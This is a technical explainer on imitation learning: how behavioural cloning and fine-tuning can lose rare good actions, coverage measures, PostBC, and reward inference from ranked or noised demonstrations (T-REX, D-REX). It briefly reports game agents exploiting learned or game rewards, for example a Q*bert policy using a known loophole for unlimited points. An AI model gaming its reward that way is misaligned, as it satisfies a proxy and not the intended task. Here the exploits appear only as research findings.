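Every demonstration in the Demo-SCORE experiments had succeeded, so the results do not show clones surpassing their demonstrators. The policy cloned from all the data succeeded less often than the demonstrators because the robot could not reliably reproduce some of their strategies. For example, people could pick up a marker pen by the edge of its cap, but the robot's policy often failed with this grasp. Demo-SCORE tended to discard such demonstrations, and it reduced the copying error, one of the two parts of the shortfall. Whether a demonstration is good therefore depends partly on who is copying it, and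 a person may not be able to judge this from the recordings alone.

The classifier in Demo-SCORE is already a simple reward model, since it learns from outcomes to score states, and the method averages those scores over each trajectory. Chen and colleagues use it to decide which recorded trajectories to copy, whereas reinforcement learning would use it to score new ones. If the first policy never succeeds, the classifier has no successes to learn from. On a long task with jelly beans, the first policy never completed the whole sequence, so Chen and colleagues had to give credit for each of five subtasks. The full success rate then rose from 0 to 20%. They also warn that discarding demonstrations can narrow the range of states the policy has learned to handle, and recommend the method for the last stage of training rather than the first.

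## How cloning can remove better alternatives from a policy

Suppose we record only five of the driver's trips. He takes the slow route 80% of the time, so the chance that all five trips are slow is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The policy that best fits five slow trips always takes the slow route and gets 4, and later training on its own trips will leave it at 4. Premature convergence in a clone means that it has stopped producing an action before anyone has compared that action with the alternatives.

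The formula for reinforcement learning shows the same thing. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, move the number $z_{\text{quick}}$ behind the quick route's probability in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_{\text{quick}}} = \pi(\text{quick})\,\big[10 - J(\pi)\big] = 6\,\pi(\text{quick})\,\big[1 - \pi(\text{quick})\big].$$

For a clone that takes the quick route 20% of the time, this is 0.96. It falls to about 0.006 at 0.1% and to zero at 0%. The quick route is worth 6 more than the slow one in all three cases, but the policy takes it less often in each successive case. A neural network with softmax outputs never reaches a probability of exactly zero, but when all five recorded trips are slow, every further pass through the data with the cloning loss lowers the quick route's probability a little more.

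We can't detect this problem from the copying error. If we average over all the samples of five trips we might have recorded, the clone takes the quick route 20% of the time and gets 5.2, the same as the driver. But a third of these clones are stuck at 4, while the others can reach 10 with further training.

Twenty recorded trips would reduce the chance of missing the quick route to about 1%. Rarer actions need more data. If the driver took the quick route only 1% of the time, 100 recorded trips would miss it 37% of the time. He would average 4.06, so a clone that always took the slow route would score 0.06 below him but 6 below the best policy. Losing a rare good action hardly affects how well the clone matches the demonstrator, even if all the possible improvement comes from taking that action more often.

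### Covering what the demonstrator does

Wagenmaker and colleagues define a minimum that a clone should meet before reinforcement learning starts. A policy has demonstrator action coverage with parameter $\gamma > 0$ if, in every state and for every action,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\, \pi_D(a \mid s).$$

If the driver takes the quick route 20% of the time and the clone takes it 2% of the time, then $\gamma = 0.1$. The clone needs about 50 trips to try the quick route once, while the driver needs about five. In general, the policy needs at most $1/\gamma$ times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce any action the demonstrator takes. The condition doesn't constrain actions that the demonstrator never takes, so a policy can meet it and still have no chance of finding a third, better route.

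Plain cloning can fail to meet this condition for any $\gamma$. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a demonstrator and a pair of tasks for which a clone that copies the recorded frequencies exactly fails at least half the time. When it fails, every policy that uses only the clone's actions does worse than the demonstrator. The guaranteed gap is tiny, about $1/(20N)$ for $N$ demonstrations, for the same reason that the driver's clone lost only 0.06. The gap to the best policy is much larger. A learner cannot work out which of the two tasks it faces from any number of the clone's own runs, and in at least one of them its expected return stays at least 1/2 below the best achievable, where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Wagenmaker and colleagues built these tasks to make cloning fail, so the result shows that the failure can happen, not that it is common.

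### Why random actions are a poor remedy

Having the clone choose uniformly at random a small fraction $\alpha$ of the time guarantees each of $A$ actions a probability of at least $\alpha/A$, but it also adds mistakes in states where the clone already acts well. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with one right and one wrong action, and a single wrong action makes the run fail. If an otherwise perfect clone chooses 1% of its actions at random, half of those will be wrong on average, and it will complete only about 61% of its runs.

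Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. To keep the copying error within the bound for plain cloning, which falls roughly as $1/N$, both the fraction of random actions and $\gamma$ must also fall roughly as $1/N$ in the worst case. More demonstrations make the clone more accurate, but they also reduce how much noise can be added within the bound, so an action the clone has missed takes longer to find through noise.

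### Allowing for uncertainty about the demonstrator

Five slow trips don't prove that the driver never takes the quick route. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose posterior behavioural cloning (PostBC), which takes this uncertainty into account. We start by treating every possible value of the driver's quick-route probability as equally plausible, then update these beliefs using the recorded trips. If $n(s)$ is the number of times the recordings contain state $s$, and $n(s,a)$ the number of times the demonstrator took action $a$ there, the average of the updated beliefs is

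$$\pi_{post}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a) + 1}{n(s) + A}.$$

After five slow trips, this gives the quick route a probability of 1/7, or 14%. After 100 trips of which 20 were quick, it gives 20.6%, close to the recorded frequency. In a state missing from the recordings, all actions are equally likely. The policy therefore varies its actions most where there is the least data about the demonstrator. A bit of extra variety does little harm there because the plain clone may well be wrong anyway.

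PostBC mixes this policy with the plain clone, giving this policy a weight of $1/\max\{A, H, \log(HN)\}$. For the driver, the weight is 1/2, so the mixture takes the quick route with probability 1/14, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to discover it. The mixture averages 4.43. In general, PostBC keeps the copying error at the same order as plain cloning, and its $\gamma$ is about $1/(A + H)$ up to logarithmic factors. This $\gamma$ hardly changes with more demonstrations. No method that matches cloning's error can guarantee a $\gamma$ much larger than $1/A$, so PostBC is close to optimal when the number of steps is no larger than the number of actions. For longer tasks, there is a gap between PostBC's guarantee and this limit.

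PostBC adds variety where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain, which isn't necessarily where it is bad. After 1,000 trips, all by the slow route, $\pi_{post}$ would give the quick route a probability of only 0.1%, however much better it was.

### Tests on robots

Robot movements vary continuously, so there are no repeated actions to count. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train an ensemble of predictors, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations, and measure how much they disagree in each state. They then train the policy on the recorded actions plus random noise, adding more noise where the predictors disagree more. The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. This stage uses supervised learning and no rewards.

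They tested it on three tasks from the robot simulator Robomimic, with a separate policy for each, and on 16 kitchen tasks from another simulator, Libero, with a single policy for all of them. One way they improved the policies was Best-of-N sampling. They recorded 2,000 attempts, labelled each a success or failure, and used offline reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action. The robot then sampled several actions from its policy at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after Best-of-N sampling. "Fixed noise" means adding the same amount of noise to the recorded actions in every state.

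| Task | Plain clone | Fixed noise | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 → 68.1 | 68.0 → 76.1 | 69.7 → 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 → 76.9 | 42.3 → 82.4 | 44.7 → 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 → 54.4 | 17.8 → 54.2 | 18.1 → 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 47.6 | 23.5 → 63.4 |

The three kinds of policy had almost the same success rates before reinforcement learning, so those rates gave little indication of which would improve most. PostBC's advantage was large on Libero but small on Square, where it was within the margin of error. Fixed noise did better than the theory might suggest, and on Can it nearly matched PostBC. With two other reinforcement learning methods, PostBC reached 75% success on some Robomimic tasks in about half as many attempts as the plain clone needed.

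Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested both methods on a real robot arm, using ten human demonstrations of putting a toy ear of corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts and Best-of-N sampling, the plain clone's successes on this task rose from 3 to 5 out of 20, and PostBC's rose from 7 to 13. On a new task, picking up a banana, the plain clone went from 2 to 10 and PostBC from 4 to 16. These results agree in direction with the simulations, but 20 trials are few, and PostBC was already ahead on both tasks before the practice attempts.

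A further experiment on Lift complicates the explanation. With Best-of-N sampling, one policy can collect the practice attempts while another proposes the actions to choose from. When the plain clone did both, the success rate was 68.1%. When the clone collected the attempts and PostBC proposed the actions, it was 82.7%, about the same as the 81.3% when PostBC did both. So the clone's attempts contained enough information to tell good actions from bad ones, but the clone proposed too few good actions. That is still a loss of alternatives, but it differs from the driver's clone, which never learns that the quick route is better.

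### Why cloning often preserves good answers

Language models usually learn from far more than ten demonstrations, and for them there is a theoretical argument that cloning tends to preserve coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse next-token prediction, which covers both pretraining and SFT. They measure coverage with

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) = P_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

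where $N$ is now the number of answers we can afford to sample for each prompt. Despite its name, this is a failure rate, so lower is better. It gives the share of the demonstrator's answers that the model produces at least $N$ times less often than the demonstrator does. For a clone that never takes the quick route, it is 0.2 for every $N$. For one that takes the quick route 1% of the time, it is 0.2 up to $N = 20$ and zero after that, because the driver takes that route 20 times as often.

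Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling to succeed when it draws about $N$ whole answers and keeps the best. They think reinforcement learning needs something similar, but say its minimal requirements are still unknown.

Cross-entropy, the average cloning loss on fresh data, is the usual measure of training progress. It equals the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio in the formula above, so a few answers with extreme ratios can dominate it. A clone that never takes the quick route has infinite divergence, even though it covers 80% of what the driver does. The divergence also tends to grow with the number of tokens in an answer.

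A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, since $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/\ln(N/e)$. But with a divergence of 2, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% requires about 1.3 billion samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that models fitted by maximum likelihood, as in cloning, usually have much better coverage than this inequality guarantees. Their bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ falls as the amount of data grows, has no explicit dependence on answer length, and tightens as $N$ increases.

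The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. Suppose a model gives many of the demonstrator's answers less than $1/N$ of their true probability. Each such answer in the training data lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least $\ln N$ relative to the demonstrator's true policy. The model can gain likelihood by overfitting the remaining answers, but with enough data this gain is limited. Its total likelihood would then be lower than the true policy's, so maximum likelihood would not have selected it. The proof applies when the true policy is among the candidates.

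A single yes-or-no choice shows why the failures stay small. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action with probability $p$, and we have $n$ examples. If $p$ is well above $1/n$, the action appears often enough that its fitted probability is very likely at least $p/2$. If $p$ is around $1/n$ or lower, the action may be missing from the examples, but it makes up at most about $1/n$ of the demonstrator's behaviour. In both cases, the share of the demonstrator's behaviour that the fitted policy fails to cover is at most of order $1/n$.

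This is an objection to the idea that cloning destroys alternatives, since it implies that cloning normally preserves nearly everything the demonstrator does. It is compatible with Wagenmaker and colleagues' results because the two papers use different measures of how much a missing action matters. For the driver who took the quick route 1% of the time, a clone without that route has a $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ of 0.01, which looks excellent, but the missing 1% was the only way to get 10. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that good answers are reasonably common in the data. If the demonstrator is right 10% of the time, an uncovered share of $\epsilon$ can lower the success rate by up to about $10\epsilon$, and the guarantee weakens as good answers become rarer. So we should worry most about good behaviour that the demonstrator seldom shows, especially when there are few demonstrations.

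### When a lower loss means worse coverage

A model that can't fit all of its data may end training with poor coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Every graph had four valid paths, and the demonstrator chose one by a rule. In 90% of the graphs, it picked odd-numbered nodes in odd-numbered layers and even-numbered nodes in even-numbered layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working it out was too hard for the model.

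The KL divergence fell throughout training. Coverage improved at first, then got worse in the second half as the model concentrated on the more common kind of graph. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model knows both rules but can't tell which one applies.

| Probability given to each rule | KL divergence | Success in one attempt | Success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
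| 50% common, 50% rare | 0.69 | 50% | 97% |
| 90% common, 10% rare | 0.33 | 82% | 94% |

The second row has a lower loss than the first and a much more reliable first attempt, but its rare rule is harder to find by repeated sampling. In the actual experiment, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ predicted success over many attempts better than KL divergence did, though the two were about equally good for small numbers of attempts.

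Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between checkpoints with a tournament. In each pairing, a checkpoint's score is the number of held-out answers to which its rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest score against any rival is lowest. On the graph task, this picked better starting points for Best-of-N sampling than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. They also propose limiting the size of individual gradient steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues reply that this wouldn't fix the small-sample problem, where the missing action never appears in the data.

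### Higher scores before reinforcement learning, lower scores after it

The graph experiment suggests that language models could score better after SFT and still be worse starting points for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions from stronger models, then trained it with reinforcement learning against a verifier that checked the final answer.

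Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of answers to each question, here 16, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 1.6%. Good alternatives can therefore become too rare for the model to learn from while their probability is still above zero.

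Repeating the same data often had the predicted effect. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct kept improving for up to four epochs (passes through the data) of SFT, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. SFT greatly raised Qwen3-4B-base's score, but the more SFT it had on repeated data, the worse it did after reinforcement learning. Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two epochs on half the data gave better results than one epoch on all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

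Training Llama3-8B-Instruct on the shortest solutions raised its score faster during SFT than training it on randomly chosen ones, but led to a significantly lower score after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues explain that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but do less to prepare it for harder reasoning. The short examples may have failed to add useful methods rather than removed ones the model already had, so this result isn't necessarily evidence of lock-in.

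To predict the final result, Kang and colleagues compared three measurements taken after SFT. Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt, and Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. With $c$ correct answers in $n$ samples, they estimate

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A question with 4 correct answers in 256 samples has a Pass@1 of 1.6% but a Pass@64 of about 69%. The third measurement is the cloning loss on held-out solutions. The table shows how well each measurement predicted the models' ranking by score after reinforcement learning, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

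| Measurement after SFT | Llama3-8B, varying data size and epochs | Mistral-12B, varying data size and epochs | Llama3-8B, varying the choice of examples | Mistral-12B, varying the choice of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

Pass@64 measures coverage of correct answers fairly directly, so its success as a predictor supports the idea that coverage limits later learning. However, the evidence is correlational, and where the number of epochs varied, it comes from only 16 versions of Llama and 10 of Mistral. Pass@1 was also a reasonable predictor, though less accurate than Pass@64.

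The success of held-out loss is compatible with the finding by Chen, Huang and colleagues that cross-entropy was unreliable. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, held-out loss eventually rose as the model made more passes over the same examples, which made it a good warning of overfitting. In the graph experiment, the loss on the data distribution kept falling while the model stopped using the rare rule, so the loss gave no warning of this. Kang and colleagues also say that held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on differently selected examples.

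### Imitating another model's reasoning

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, found a stronger negative effect in models that answer questions about images. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, to write out its reasoning from image descriptions, then kept the answers that an automatic check judged correct. This gave an SFT set of 126,413 examples.

Even before any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on these examples lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on six mathematical reasoning benchmarks from 31.8 to 21.6 with 25,000 examples and to 12.7 with the full set. Models with 7 billion parameters had almost the same relative drop as smaller ones. Chen, Tu and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models as producing "pseudo reasoning paths", which look like the teacher's reasoning but are often long, hesitant, uninformative or wrong. Fine-tuning on a separate set of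 55,000 examples in which the teacher stopped to correct itself did no better, with a score of 21.3.

They also report that doing SFT before GRPO lowered performance by an average of 12.7% for models already trained to follow instructions. The rewards combined fixed rules with a learned reward model for open-ended questions. The fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning with higher rewards and longer answers, but finished with worse performance than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. They conclude that SFT locks such models into rigid imitation and limits exploration.

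That explanation is plausible, but the drop after SFT alone suggests another possibility, that fine-tuning damaged skills the model already had and left reinforcement learning with more to repair. The SFT data also did not match the benchmarks well. The teacher model wrote its reasoning without seeing the images, and only about a fifth of the examples came from mathematics datasets, although all six benchmarks tested mathematical reasoning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of imitation than against SFT in general.

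### When fine-tuning first helps

Developers disagree about whether SFT should come first. Kang and colleagues note that the technical report on DeepSeek-R1 describes some initial SFT as necessary, while the one on Llama 4 states that too much can constrain reinforcement learning. Both can be right, because cloning can add alternatives as well as remove them. Cloning the driver raises coverage of the quick route from zero to 0.2 in a policy that never took it, but lowers coverage from 0.5 to 0.2 in the policy that began by choosing each route half the time.

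The experiments on language models fit this picture fairly well:

| Starting model | Demonstrations | Score after SFT | Score after reinforcement learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | More examples from one dataset | Rises | Rises | Kang and colleagues |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Same examples for more epochs | Rises for up to 4 epochs | Levels off after 2 epochs | Kang and colleagues |
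| Qwen3-4B-base | Same examples for more epochs | Well above the base model | Falls | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-base | Longest solutions, or a mix of longest and shortest | Well above the base model | Rises | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL, already instruction-tuned | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from image descriptions | Falls | Falls | Chen, Tu and colleagues |

The amount of fresh data and the number of epochs seem to have the effects the theory predicts. New examples can show the model solutions it would rarely have found by itself, while repeated passes increase the probability it assigns to the particular solutions it has already seen. The best number of epochs was usually more than one, so the aim is to repeat the data but stop before the held-out loss rises sharply.

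The starting model also matters. Mistral and Qwen3 were trained on the same SFT and reinforcement learning data, but only Mistral clearly benefited from more SFT examples. A likely reason is that Qwen3 already produced enough correct solutions for reinforcement learning, so ordinary demonstrations added little. SFT on the longest solutions, or on 10,000 of the longest plus 10,000 of the shortest, still improved Qwen3's final result, so short examples needn't be harmful when longer ones accompany them. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and the experiments by Kang and colleagues cover only mathematics, with answers of at most about 8,000 tokens. Larger models may start with better coverage, in which case they would need fewer demonstrations but would also have more coverage to lose from narrow ones.

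## Reward models learned from flawed demonstrations

A reward model can help a policy outperform its demonstrator only if it gives higher scores to better behaviour, including behaviour that nobody demonstrated. When demonstrations are the only data, the natural way to build a reward model is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what the demonstrator did. In its standard form, this method has the same main limit as cloning, which is that it can lock in the demonstrator's suboptimal behaviour.

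### Why an inferred reward favours the demonstrator

Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or close to it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a poor demonstrator therefore leads to a reward function that gives poor behaviour high reward, and that a policy trained on that function behaves poorly too.

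The driver who takes the slow route 80% of the time shows how this happens. A common version of the method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the demonstrator takes an action more often the higher its reward is. For a single choice, the assumption is

$$\pi_D(a) \propto e^{c\,\hat r(a)},$$

where the positive number $c$ describes how consistently the demonstrator picks the better action. Fitting this to an 80:20 split gives

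$$\hat r(\text{slow}) - \hat r(\text{quick}) = \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx \frac{1.39}{c}.$$

The slow route gets the higher reward whatever the value of $c$. A policy that maximises this reward always takes the slow route and gets 4, less than the 5.2 of an exact clone. Like sampling from a clone at low temperature, the method can correct occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more common.

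Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that methods that maximise likelihood tend to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. Adding more demonstrators doesn't help if most of them share a fault. In one of the paper's proofs, one demonstrator chooses the better of two actions almost every time, while many others always choose the worse one. If there are enough of these others, the inferred reward favours the worse action. This happens even if the method starts with a separate value of $c$ for the bad demonstrators, because enough of them outweigh the good one at any fixed setting.

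Many different reward functions can also fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every set of demonstrations. Practical methods need another rule to choose among the reward functions that fit, and these rules usually select one under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal.

### Adding a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues proposed Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which also requires a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. T-REX learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, rather than one that justifies the demonstrations. Any strict ranking rules out the all-zero reward.

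T-REX uses a neural network that gives each state a score $\hat r(s)$, and a trajectory's score is the sum over its states. The training loss is the one for the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to every pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s)\Big).$$

This stage is ordinary supervised learning. It requires no actions from the demonstrator and no new attempts at the task.

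Twelve ranked demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. T-REX therefore cuts short snippets from both trajectories in a pair and labels the one from the better trajectory as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good run can contain a poor stretch, but snippets provide many more training pairs. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs, with each snippet 50 to 100 observations long. The snippet from the better trajectory never started earlier in the game than the one from the worse trajectory. Otherwise the network would sometimes have compared the opening of a good game with a late stage of a bad one and learned to penalise progress.

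Finally, T-REX freezes the reward model and trains a new policy against it with reinforcement learning, without further human judgements. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training.

### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 complete playthroughs by a reinforcement learning agent at different points in its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score and number of lives from the reward model so that it couldn't use them directly. They trained each policy for 50 million frames. The table also shows results for rankings supplied by people.

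| Game | Best demonstration | Clone without action labels | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Human comparisons that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
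| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. These results somewhat overstate its typical performance because they come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score. Someone without the true reward couldn't have chosen the run this way.

The best demonstration is a fairer standard of comparison than the clone, which was trained on screen images without the demonstrator's actions. A second model, trained on 20,000 steps of random play, inferred those actions. The clone scored below the average demonstration in every game, and the missing action labels may explain much of that. However, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which rewards a policy for behaviour that a classifier can't tell apart from the demonstrator's, was given the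 actions and still failed on most games. Brown and colleagues also tried cloning only the best demonstrations, but they found no cut-off that improved on using all 12, probably because so few examples remained.

Brown and colleagues tested the reward model directly by comparing its scores with the true returns of trajectories much better than any it had learned from. The two agreed well on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which none of the demonstrations had achieved. This is good evidence that a reward model learned from flawed demonstrations can correctly rank behaviour better than those demonstrations.

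Q*bert has by far the largest improvement in the table, but it is weaker evidence because the learned reward matched the true score poorly. The policy did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. So a policy can surpass its demonstrator with an inaccurate reward model if behaviour that raises the learned reward happens to raise the true score.

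T-REX scored zero on Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and fighting enemies. When it learned from novice human players, it beat their best demonstration on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best demonstration scored 2,600, and 551 on Ms Pacman, where the best scored 1,360. Like Hero, both games involve mazes and several competing aims. On Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games that ended in neither a clear win nor a clear loss.

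T-REX sometimes made a simulated robot faster without changing how it moved. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner that should go forward as fast as possible. The best of its nine worst demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5 by crawling, and the T-REX policy also crawled but covered 46.9. An agent trained on the true reward reached 199. With better demonstrations, in which the robot had begun to run upright, T-REX reached 143, compared with 90 for the best demonstration. On the four-legged Ant, the learned reward matched the true one less closely, and the policy covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

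Poor demonstrators are also easier to beat. An earlier method that combined Atari demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons made during training surpassed its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations scored on average 38 times as high as those given to T-REX. It outscored T-REX on Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong.

### How many ranking errors T-REX tolerates

People who rank demonstrations make mistakes, so Brown and colleagues tested how ranking errors affect T-REX on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They started with the correct order and repeatedly swapped neighbouring trajectories. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of all pairs were in the wrong order. These swaps mostly misorder trajectories of similar quality, so the errors were mild.

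For the human rankings in the table, six paid online workers read a short description of each Atari game and judged each pair of videos, and the majority vote set the label. With these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Its tolerance for wrong labels depends on the task. On Beam Rider it did as well with 37% of the comparisons wrong as with none, while on Enduro, with 41% wrong, it learned nothing useful. T-REX also failed to match the best demonstration on Pong and Hero, even though most pairs in those games were labelled correctly.

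The order in which demonstrations were produced may also serve as a rough ranking. When Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations this way, counting the learning agent's later ones as better, the results were mostly comparable to those with the true ranking. This requires recordings of a learner who is improving, so it doesn't work for a driver with a settled habit.

### Making a ranking with noise

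*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which generates the ranking by adding noise to a clone of the demonstrator. D-REX trains the clone on the demonstrations, then has it perform the task many times at several noise levels, where the noise level $\alpha$ is the fraction of actions chosen at random. It ranks every run with less noise above every run with more, and passes this ranking to T-REX. For Atari, D-REX used ten demonstrations to generate 100 ranked runs, 20 at each of five noise levels from 2% to 100%.

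The method assumes that more noise makes the clone worse. Suppose the clone takes the best action with probability $b$ in every state, and there are many actions, so that a random one is almost always wrong. The share of wrong actions is then about

$$1 - b\,(1 - \alpha).$$

For $b = 0.7$, it rises from 30% without noise to 65% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100% at $\alpha = 1$. Brown and colleagues also checked the assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

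D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of these nine tasks. This time the clone was trained on the demonstrator's actions, so the comparison with cloning is fairer. As before, the D-REX figures are for the best of three training runs.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
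| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 |

In most of the games, the clone scored close to the average demonstration, as the theory of cloning predicts. The Q*bert policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On Hopper, the D-REX scores varied so much between attempts that the average means little. Even so, the results show that an agent can sometimes surpass the demonstrator by learning only from demonstrations, with no rewards or human judgements provided.

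In the driver's case, the automatic ranking is reversed. Choosing between his two routes at random has an average return of 7, higher than his 5.2, so adding noise improves his clone instead of making it worse. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by requiring demonstrations that are better than random behaviour.

Meeting that requirement isn't always enough. Suppose there is also a dead end with a return of 0, which the driver never takes. Random choice now averages 4.67, and more noise does make the clone worse on average. But noise also reduces the share of slow trips from 80% to 33% and raises the share of quick trips from 20% to 33%. If D-REX compares the clone's trips with completely random ones, it ranks a slow trip above a quick one four times as often as the reverse. It correctly learns to avoid the dead end, but it also learns the driver's bad habit of taking the slow route. The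 fitted reward puts that route $\ln 4$ above the quick one, the same gap that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produced with $c = 1$.

Noise can thus show what separates competent behaviour from random behaviour. In many games, the same features, such as shooting more enemies, staying alive and passing more cars, also separate excellent play from competent play. The method cannot correct a fault that the demonstrator shows consistently, because noise makes that fault rarer. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a competing method for demonstrators of mixed skill, objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains. It also warns that a policy trained on a fixed reward model can reach states that the demonstrations never covered, where the model's scores may be unreliable.

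### Demonstrators limited by their controls

Sometimes the demonstrator knows how the robot should move but can't make it move that way with the available controls. A person using a joystick to move a robot arm may control only one axis at a time, so the arm goes sideways, then forward, then down, stopping between moves, even though the robot could move diagonally. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn from such demonstrations. Ranking them would help little, because even the best one has the same limitation.

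Their method takes from the demonstrations only how far each state is from the goal, and ignores the actions. A network learns a progress score $f(s)$, which for a demonstrated state $k$ steps before the goal should equal $\delta^k$, with $\delta$ slightly below 1. If $\delta = 0.95$, the goal has a score of 1, a state 10 steps earlier about 0.60 and a state 20 steps earlier about 0.36. The reward for moving from one state to the next is the change in this score,

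$$\hat r(s_h, s_{h+1}) = f(s_{h+1}) - f(s_h).$$

Later rewards count for less in the training objective, so it pays to make progress quickly, by whatever actions.

An earlier version of this idea pushed the scores of all states the policy visited towards zero, to keep the network from giving high scores to unfamiliar states. This discouraged shortcuts, which consist of states the demonstrator never visited. Li and colleagues instead fill in those scores by interpolation. Suppose the policy leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it five moves later, 10 steps from the goal. The method gives the four states in between the scores for 18, 16, 14 and 12 steps, so the shortcut earns a steady reward.

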